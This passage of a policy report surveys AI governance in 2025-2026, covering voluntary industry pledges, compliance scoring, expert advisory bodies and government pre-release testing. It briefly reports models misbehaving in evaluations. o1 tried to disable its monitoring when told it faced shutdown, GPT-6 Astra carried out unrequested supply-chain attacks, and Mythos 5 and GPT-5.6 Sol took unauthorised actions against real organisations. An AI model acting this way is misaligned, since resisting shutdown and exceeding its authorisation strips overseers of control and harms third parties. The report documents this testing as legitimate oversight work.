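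The signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), and that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them. This wording suits both companies that want the accord to become a mild federal law and companies that want to avoid any law.

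David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that companies were taking responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only a start (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg also told reporters it was a start.

The accord has so far done little to stop state lawsuits or legislation. California sued OpenAI seven weeks after the signing, and states were still legislating in early December. No legislature had yet turned the four layers into law, though ten weeks is too short a time to expect that.

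The government has followed up this pledge more closely than the one in 2023. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, made up of senior officials from several agencies, to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due by 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's last deadline. The officials will then know whether the companies have met the deadlines, and could recommend a law if they have not. That possibility is the closest thing the accord has to a penalty, and its strength depends on how willing the president is to act on such a recommendation.

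### The Paris declaration of November 2026

Six weeks after the Washington signing, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about fifty political leaders, company executives, researchers and campaigners, some by video. The meeting ended with a declaration on AI safety that both governments and companies signed. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists France, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands and Bahrain among the signatories. Global News adds Japan, which took part in the meeting but is not on that list.

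Ten companies signed in Paris, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face. Of these, only OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed the White House accord. Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia are not on Sabah's list. Neither pledge includes the whole industry, and full industry membership had the most effect in the experiments on environmental programmes.

According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the companies promised to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, build ways of shutting them down, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Both sides agreed to work towards a common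 way of evaluating models, publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, and improve early warnings about serious incidents.

Deterring regulation makes little sense as a motive in France, Finland and the Netherlands, where the AI Act already applies. The companies had more to gain there from a common method of evaluation, which could spare them repeating similar tests for several governments. The promise to clarify liability also suggests more law. Companies may welcome clearer liability rules because they would know what risks they were taking on, but they could end up paying more.

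In Canada the declaration could plausibly take the place of a law. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents, but that voluntary standards had already failed and these would too without regulators to follow up. The Canadian government had recently made another voluntary agreement with AI companies, on the noise and pollution of data centres, which suggests that it prefers pledges to rules. But relying on a pledge is the government's choice, and there is no evidence that the companies signed the declaration to bring that about.

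### What companies have done about the 2023 commitments

If pledges sometimes replace laws, it matters whether companies keep them. Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence on each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

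On average, the companies met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 per cent. The table gives the results by commitment, with four of the companies for comparison.

| Commitment | Average of 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Apple |
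|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 71% | 14% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 25% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 0% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 0% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
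| Security of model weights | 23% | 67% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

The score for labelling is high partly because the researchers gave full marks to the half of the companies that built no models producing audio or images. The eight companies that did build such models averaged 84 per cent, still the best result for any commitment.

The paper gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17 and 23 per cent. They differ because Palantir has all three points in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among the companies with none. Either way, most companies had published nothing that showed they were keeping this promise.

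All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered all the risks named in the commitments.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74 per cent, while the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September. The extra two months can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of what looks like compliance may be work the companies would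 have done anyway. The study scored only companies that had signed, so there is no baseline for judging how much the pledge added.

### What public documents can prove

All these scores may be too low because they measure what companies published about themselves. A company that protects its weights well but doesn't disclose its methods, perhaps for good security reasons, gets a zero. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any proof.

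The scores may also be too high, because a company can earn a point with a claim that nobody has checked. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnership with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A modest step also earned the same point as a thorough programme if both met the minimum. Loose wording such as "protect children" left room for disagreement about what counted, and the two scorers gave different answers in about a quarter of cases before the team discussed them.

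The researchers did not accept all of the companies' claims. Meta claimed that it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but got no point because it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems. Because this kind of check only compares a claim with the promise, it cannot detect a false claim that matches.

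Evidence of whether companies follow their policies has mostly come from their own admissions or from accidents. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's late evaluation in 2024 because Anthropic disclosed it. In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI, the top scorer in 2024, of failing to follow its own internal policies before the Hugging Face breach. If the state proves this, it will show that good documents are a poor guide to what happens inside a company under pressure. The earlier score could still have been accurate, since the events are two years apart.

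The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check, and Zhang and colleagues found that eight of the twenty signatories have not kept it. A company could keep it by publishing a weak framework, and many did, judging by the low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave.

The companies at Seoul also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. It is hard to say that the four companies that have since weakened or abandoned their commitments to pause development broke this promise, because the Seoul text lets each company choose its thresholds and revise its framework. But the optimistic result in Maxwell and colleagues' model rules out promises like this one, which a company can redefine when keeping them becomes expensive.

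Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, suit each company's business, and come with public evidence that companies are keeping them. The 2026 pledges partly meet these recommendations. The White House accord includes dates, which the 2023 commitments lacked, but it applies the same four layers to Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as to companies that mainly build models. The Paris declaration offers more public evidence, since evaluation results in a standard format would let outsiders compare models. The official announcement gave no timetable for this and no penalties, according to Libnanews (2026).

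Under the accord, a company's auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish them. A company can meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor, even if nobody outside the company ever reads the report.

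## Expert advisory bodies

A government that wants to know what to require of AI companies often appoints an expert advisory body, a group of specialists that can recommend rules but cannot make them. The government is free to ignore its recommendations. Technology executives wrote the White House accord of 2026 themselves, but that is less common.

Unlike an expert advisory body, a regulator such as the European AI Office can demand documents from a developer. A lobby group also gives advice, but its members pay it to promote their interests. A test institute runs its own experiments on AI models, whereas an advisory body mostly weighs other people's results.

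An advisory body can still bring companies and governments closer together. It can supply terms that both sides use and settle what counts as evidence, such as whether a worrying laboratory test is enough to justify a law or whether legislators should wait until someone is hurt. It can also propose a provision that both sides accept, partly because neither wrote it. If the same people advise several governments, they can carry ideas from one to another.

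The political scientist Peter Haas studied this last route. In 1992 he described "epistemic communities", groups of specialists whom policymakers in several countries trust on a particular problem. Members share values, a view of what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim, so people who merely sit on the same committee don't qualify. His best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean, where ecologists helped persuade governments that disagreed about much else to adopt a joint plan.

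### The EU's High-Level Expert Group

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to its High-Level Expert Group on AI to advise it. Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. In April 2019 the group published *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. A notice in the document describes the guidelines as the group's joint view and not an official position of the Commission, although Commission staff helped prepare them.

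The guidelines set seven requirements, and most of them reappear in the AI Act as duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Transparency became Article 13, human agency and oversight became Article 14, and technical robustness and safety became Article 15. Article 10, on training data, covers data governance and bias checks, which correspond to the requirements on privacy and fairness. Accountability is spread over several articles on documentation, record-keeping and quality management. Only the requirement on society and the environment stayed largely voluntary. The Act's preamble names the expert group and lists its seven principles, which shows that the Act drew on the guidelines.

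The group had much less influence on the rules for frontier models. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act set no duties for general-purpose models, and according to CSIS, the EU scrambled to add rules on generative AI after ChatGPT appeared.

Metzinger had wanted the guidelines to include red lines, uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His slides from March 2019 record that the text no longer contained any non-negotiable red lines. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, gives a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*. She said that industry members had played down the risks of AI, and that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the trade association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was taken out. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. A section on the long-term risks of highly intelligent systems was also removed. Haggstrom (2019)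 writes in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that he worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines, none of which reached the final version.

All three critics wanted stronger guidelines, so they are not neutral, but their accounts are consistent with each other. It is less clear how the companies could have prevailed with 23 of the 52 seats. One explanation is that the group worked by consensus, which lets a determined minority keep out a sentence that most members want. The timetable in Metzinger's slides shows that the group's February 2019 meeting was meant to reach consensus in principle on the first two chapters.

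Metzinger called the outcome ethics-washing, meaning ethical debates held to delay, avoid or replace regulation. Later events partly contradict him. The group's second report, in June 2019, called for a ban on scoring people on a mass scale, and the AI Act prohibits social scoring along with several other practices. The guidelines may have delayed a law, but they did not replace one. In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject.

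### The California working group

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted by the California State Assembly). He then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group to supply that analysis.

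The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report in June. Its members came from universities and the Carnegie Endowment, and none came from companies. Companies could comment on the draft, and industry sent at least a quarter of the more than 60 responses. The final report summarises these comments without naming who made them, so readers cannot tell which changes companies asked for.

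Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) interpreted Newsom's demand for empirical analysis broadly in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They argued that because the science of AI is young, policymakers should use modelling, simulations, historical cases and tests in which researchers try to make a model misbehave, as well as evidence of harm that has already occurred. They pointed to the Stern Review, a British study that used economic models to estimate that unchecked climate change could cost 5 per cent of GDP a year, against about 1 per cent for reducing emissions. Governments could act on such an estimate before most of the damage occurred.

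The report's AI examples came largely from tests on companies' own models. In one, OpenAI's o1 model was led to believe it would be shut down, and it tried to disable the monitoring 5 per cent of the time. The report considered none of these cases likely to show an immediate danger, but it concluded that oversight should include models companies use internally. SB 53 covers internal use.

The report did not endorse any bill, but legislators used it as a guide. The Assembly's analysis says that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The table compares the report with the bill.

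| What the report favoured | What SB 53 did |
|---|---|
| Public information on safety and security practices | Adopted, through published frameworks and transparency reports |
| Mandatory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, starting with a narrow list of harms | Adopted; members of the public can also report |
| Protection for whistleblowers, with contractors as an option to consider | Adopted for employees only |
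| Independent evaluation of models, with legal protection for the researchers who do it | Left out; large developers only disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Public information on where training data comes from and how people use the models | Left out, though an earlier California law covers some training data |
| Thresholds that do not rest on training compute alone or on generic measures of company size | Combined compute with company revenue |
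| A way to update thresholds and replace the measures behind them | Adopted in weaker form; a state department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |

The wording of SB 53 is strong evidence that its drafters copied from the report. One sentence in the report names three main ways to make AI companies more open: protecting whistleblowers, having third parties evaluate models, and giving the public more information. The findings at the start of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, repeat that sentence almost word for word but leave out third-party evaluations. The report also gives three practical tests for a threshold: how early a developer can know it is covered, how easily anyone can measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check it. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider almost the same three points when it recommends changes.

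Legislators went against the advice on company size. The advisers warned that small firms can build influential and risky models, and gave DeepSeek as an example, but SB 53's revenue threshold exempts small firms from most duties. The law does avoid the opposite mistake they described, covering big companies in other industries that are only trying out AI, because its revenue test applies only to developers above the compute threshold.

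The working group deserves only part of the credit for SB 53. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, described it as turning companies' voluntary commitments into law, and those commitments were older than the group's report. The group gave Governor Newsom, who had vetoed an earlier bill, a reason to sign this one. Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the group in a statement from the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Both sides could accept the experts' proposals without the part that companies resisted most. Legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 to meet opponents' objections, according to the California State Assembly.

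### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024, by contrast, the US Department of Homeland Security gave company chiefs seats on its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board. Members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, alongside public officials, civil rights leaders and academics such as Li. The board's task was to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems.

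In November 2024 the department published a framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Developers, for instance, were to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The framework was voluntary, and several of the companies on the board had already made similar promises, so they gave up little by agreeing to it.

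The board ended before it could find out whether anyone followed the framework. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the department's acting secretary ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. A letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) accepted that every president may choose his own advisers, but objected that the department had no replacements ready. In March, the department abolished the board itself through the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The notice followed an executive order directing officials to identify unnecessary committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025).

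### International panels

Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for a shared account of the science. The result was the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which has had two main editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft, but the writers decided the final text. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line. The AI report's writers therefore did not face the consensus problem that Metzinger describes, but no government has committed itself to the report's contents.

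Bengio and colleagues do not list the United States among the countries that nominated panel members in 2026, although most of the leading developers are American. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were still among 18 industry organisations that reviewed the draft.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so it influences policy through its terms and evidence. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may choose the wrong measures, while one that waits for proof may act too late. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 used both the categories and the dilemma eight months after the first edition appeared.

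Advisory bodies also exert influence through what they leave out. The 2026 edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation and to complement other work, including that of a new UN panel. The change also brings the report's scope closer to that of company frameworks. A government that relied on the report alone would learn little about harms that companies have been less willing to include in their frameworks.

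The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or employer. They are to summarise the evidence on AI every year without prescribing policy. The panel's advantage over the Bengio report is that it answers to nearly every country, including many with no AI developers of their own.

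The EU's scientific panel of independent experts comes closest to having real power. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU or should be subject to the duties for frontier models.

Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate a larger one, using only 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold. If the panel suspects that the model is as good at cyberattacks as models above the threshold, it can send the Commission a formal alert with its reasons. The Commission then decides whether to act. It may ask for documents, test the model and designate it as a systemic risk, which would bring the developer under Article 55.

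China has a similar body. In November 2026, an expert committee of the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026). Staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed, as did researchers from Britain and other countries. For risks that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, setting capability thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut a system down. These ideas also underlie Western company frameworks, and they have reached Chinese experts and companies before Chinese law, whose binding rules do not yet take this approach. However, the report does not represent any institution's position, and the contributions of company staff do not commit their employers to anything.

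### The same people in several places

The names in these documents overlap a good deal. The table shows some of the people who worked on more than one.

| Person | *International AI Safety Report* (2026) | EU Code of Practice | California report | Other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Chair | Working-group chair | Reviewed the draft | |
| Rishi Bommasani | Writer | Working-group vice-chair | Lead writer | |
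| Scott Singer | Writer | | Lead writer | |
| Marietje Schaake | Senior adviser | Working-group chair | | |
| Markus Anderljung | Informal reviewer | Working-group vice-chair | Reviewed the draft | |
| Anka Reuel | | Working-group vice-chair | Writer | |
| Fei-Fei Li | | | Co-lead | Homeland Security board |
| Malcolm Murray | Chapter lead | | | World Internet Conference report |

Some of the California authors had also written a recommendation on incident reporting for the federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. Bommasani and colleagues based their own chapter on it, and a version of the idea then became law in SB 53. This sequence is consistent with experts carrying ideas between governments.

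Overlap of this kind can make agreement look stronger than it is, because agreement between two reports that share an author gives legislators less evidence than agreement between reports by different people. Bommasani helped write both the California report and the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. The California report took its definition of artificial general intelligence from that edition, and the Assembly's analysis cited both documents.

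Third-party evaluation shows the limits of the experts' influence. Bengio, Bommasani, Anderljung and Reuel worked on both the EU Code and the California report, and both texts supported outside evaluation, but the requirement survived only in the Code and not in SB 53. Shared advisers therefore better explain why the proposal came up in both places than why only the EU kept it.

These experts only partly fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community, because they do not share a view of what causes the problem. The California group's reviewers included Bengio, who warns that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who is sceptical of such predictions. People who expect a catastrophe can support disclosure because they want early warning, while sceptics can support it because they want companies to show their evidence. That may be why advisory bodies have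 agreed on transparency more easily than on limits to what companies may build.

Governments may also keep choosing the same experts because they already agree with them, in which case the experts have less influence than the table suggests. A simpler reason for the overlap is that few people know both the technology and the policy well enough to be useful.

### Advisers inside companies

Companies also appoint advisers, and OpenAI has had several kinds. Under its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews test results and recommends what to do, but senior managers make the decision. In October 2025 the company set up a council of outside experts on well-being, which advises on matters such as how ChatGPT should respond to users in distress. OpenAI kept responsibility for those decisions, and neither group can stop a release.

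In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its board's Safety and Security Committee would be able to delay a release until the committee's safety concerns were met. It is therefore no longer purely advisory. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee at that point, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The power to delay a release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not released the model responsible. Preventing that kind of incident requires authority over training and testing.

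Outside advisers who cannot block a company's decision can still put pressure on the company by resigning. In 2022 Axon announced a plan for drones armed with its Taser stun guns, against the advice of most of its AI ethics board. Nine of the board's members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The threat of resignation works only if the company cares about bad publicity, and advisers can carry it out only once. Companies can also dismiss their advisers. In 2019 Google dissolved an outside council on AI ethics little more than a week after announcing it, following protests over some of its members.

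### How to tell whether a body is independent

An advisory body cannot compel anyone to act, so its value depends largely on whether people have reason to believe it. That depends partly on who appoints the members, who funds the work, what evidence the members can see, and whether anyone has to respond to their advice.

Officials who appoint an advisory body can also dismiss it. The Homeland Security board depended entirely on the department, and it ended with the administration that created it. The AI Act protects the EU's scientific panel better, since abolishing the panel would require changing the law. The Commission selects its members, but they must be independent of AI developers.

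Financial ties are harder to trace, because an adviser listed under a university may also have a commercial interest. Li, for example, was running World Labs, an AI company she had co-founded, while she led the California group. This does not show that her advice was biased, and a rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who understand the technology. Members of the EU panel have to declare their interests publicly, which lets readers judge for themselves. Governments also have interests, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that works with the leading developers, provides much of the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*.

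The most independent bodies tend to have the least access to evidence. OpenAI's board committee can see internal test results, but OpenAI's board appoints it. The California and international reports relied mainly on published research, including what companies chose to disclose. Bengio and colleagues draw on security analyses by AI companies for evidence of real-world cyberattacks that use AI. The EU panel can partly overcome this problem by asking the Commission to demand information from a developer on its behalf.

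A duty to reply is the rarest of the four. When the Commission published its plans for AI regulation in February 2020, two members of its own expert group complained in Tagesspiegel Background (*Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*) that it had not listened to them. The Commission did not have to explain which advice it had rejected. The US Secretary of Transportation, by contrast, must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, and must give reasons for any refusal. California had no such rule for its working group, so legislators could remove third-party evaluations from the experts' sentence without explaining why.

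## Government testing partnerships and joint standards work

A government testing institute, unlike most advisory bodies, can examine a model months before its public release, but only if the developer agrees. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026).

Government testing bodies work with developers through public-private partnerships, which are ongoing arrangements in which a government body and companies share work, access or information. The company provides the model, often without its usual safeguards, and the government provides classified knowledge and staff cleared to use it. The government also adds credibility, since the public has more reason to believe a government laboratory than a company evaluating its own product.

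Neither governments nor AI companies can do all of this work alone. For example, officials at the US National Nuclear Security Administration know which questions would help someone build a nuclear bomb, but much of that knowledge is secret, and they don't run a chatbot. In 2025 the agency and Anthropic built a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The agency drew up a list of warning signs that it could share, and Anthropic turned the list into software. Anthropic reported that in early tests the filter correctly sorted about 96 per cent of a set of invented conversations.

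### The British and American agreements

AISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model. It began testing unreleased models in the winter of 2023–24 and has since added partners one at a time, according to its published updates. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models and signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. A partnership with Microsoft, announced on 5 May 2026, covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society could withstand misuse. Some of this access goes well beyond talking to a model. For example, one AISI team attacks the software that companies use to monitor their own models at work.

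The American institute, CAISI, signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on the same day as the British deal with Microsoft. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the institute, says that officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and specialists from other parts of government can take part.

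Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says the five companies are all of the major American frontier labs, but that leaves out Meta.

The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, and late that year they jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. A joint test spares the company from going through the same tests twice. It also gives the American institute, CAISI, access to the staff and tools of the larger AISI. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

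CAISI's position inside the government is also weak. Congress has never given it permanent legal standing. In April 2026 it lost a new director, the former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. White House officials had been concerned about his ties to Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that Tom's Hardware cites. His successor resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since.

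### One evaluation, from access to system card

AISI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how such evaluations proceed and how little outsiders can learn about their effects.

Before a developer provides a model for government testing, the two sides need terms on confidentiality, security and publication. OpenAI already had a voluntary arrangement with AISI. AISI received a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Classifiers are separate programs that monitor user requests and the model's actions and block dangerous activity. Switching them off lets testers see how the model itself behaves, which would matter if someone stole the weights and ran the model without them.

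AISI ran Astra as an agent in a simulation to test whether it kept to its task. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, tampering with software to reach the organisations that use it. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. Astra is also better at hacking, so part of the increase may come from attacks that Sol would have tried but failed to finish.

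An institute normally shares its findings privately with the developer before publishing anything, so that the developer has time to fix weaknesses before attackers can read about them. The developer then decides whether to retrain the model, add safeguards, delay the release or go ahead, and neither AISI nor CAISI can stop a release.

OpenAI published its own account on release day in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document describing the model's tests and safeguards. By then the company had extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all customer use of Astra with tools. Internally, it had isolated the model more strictly, encrypted stored copies, and required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it widely. When testers find a way past a model's refusals, OpenAI checks that the same method fails on later versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra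 refused 91.5 per cent of requests in one set of such attacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

It is hard to credit AISI with any one of these changes. OpenAI says the customer monitoring grew out of its experience running Astra internally, and it had tightened its controls after the Hugging Face breach in July.

The two published accounts also differ. In the system card, OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct, because most coding tasks give a model little reason to break into anything, whereas a hacking exercise offers a shortcut through somebody else's system. OpenAI had already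 added a caution to the card on 9 September that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Its revision log up to 29 September lists no change in response to AISI, though AISI's post was only a day old by then.

The effect of testing was clearer in 2025, when OpenAI credited both institutes with finding security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent and said it took no more than one business day to fix those that CAISI reported. A specific software fault is easier to fix, and to take credit for fixing, than a model's tendency to exceed its instructions.

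The tests can cause harm. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access with key cyber classifiers turned off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). AISI disclosed the incident and has since changed the security of its test environment. When a government asks for models without safeguards, it takes on part of the developer's duty to contain them.

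### How the June 2026 order became voluntary

In spring 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Reports in early May said that Mythos had prompted the White House to consider requiring government review of new models before release.

Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that officials had a draft order ready by the end of the month and that the White House had invited leading AI executives before abruptly postponing the signing. In *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the law firm Morrison Foerster attributes the delay to concerns that the order could make American AI less competitive.

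On 2 June, President Trump signed an order nearly identical to the late-May draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable differences. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in the draft. This shorter review was the companies' visible gain in the last round, though some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The order also gives the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role. BGR does not list a change from mandatory to voluntary review, so officials had probably given up on compulsion before that draft.

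The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good a model is at cyberattack and for setting the level at which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides which models qualify. Officials had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early. The order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

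The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and software companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be taking part. The EU Code's 20 business days, by contrast, are a recommended minimum.

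The order is also narrower than the agreements with CAISI. It deals only with cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model just because the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Although the Commerce Department had presented CAISI in May as industry's main contact for testing, the order has an intelligence agency decide which models it covers.

### Who has taken part

The White House finished the framework in time to discuss it with companies on 4 August. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and would share the details only with participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

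Accounts conflict on which companies agreed to take part. Nolan reports that the companies at the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, accepted the arrangement. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* states that the White House had not confirmed which companies would participate or whether any had agreed to submit a model. A week after the meeting, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the government had announced no agreements. These accounts would be compatible if executives accepted the plan at the meeting without committing a particular model to it, as they may have. Attendance is therefore weak evidence that a company is participating.

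Most of what is known about the framework comes from people familiar with the briefing. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under the framework, companies should submit models that are nearly ready for launch. Testing this late lets testers examine nearly the same model that customers will get, but it leaves little time for retraining if they find a serious fault. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees have limited access to it. That would reduce the danger from internal use of unreleased models, which the Hugging Face breach exposed. It would also give companies a good reason not to volunteer, because they could be unable to use their best model for up to a month.

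The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Review before release matters most for these models because developers cannot recall published weights. But the open models that most worry U.S. officials come from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. American developers of open models fear that the framework will lead customers to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

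Critics of the secrecy come from opposite sides. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public. Both have a point. A company that needs federal contracts, or fears export controls like those the government placed on Mythos in June, may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review. Outsiders cannot check whether officials apply the criteria equally to rival companies while those criteria stay secret.

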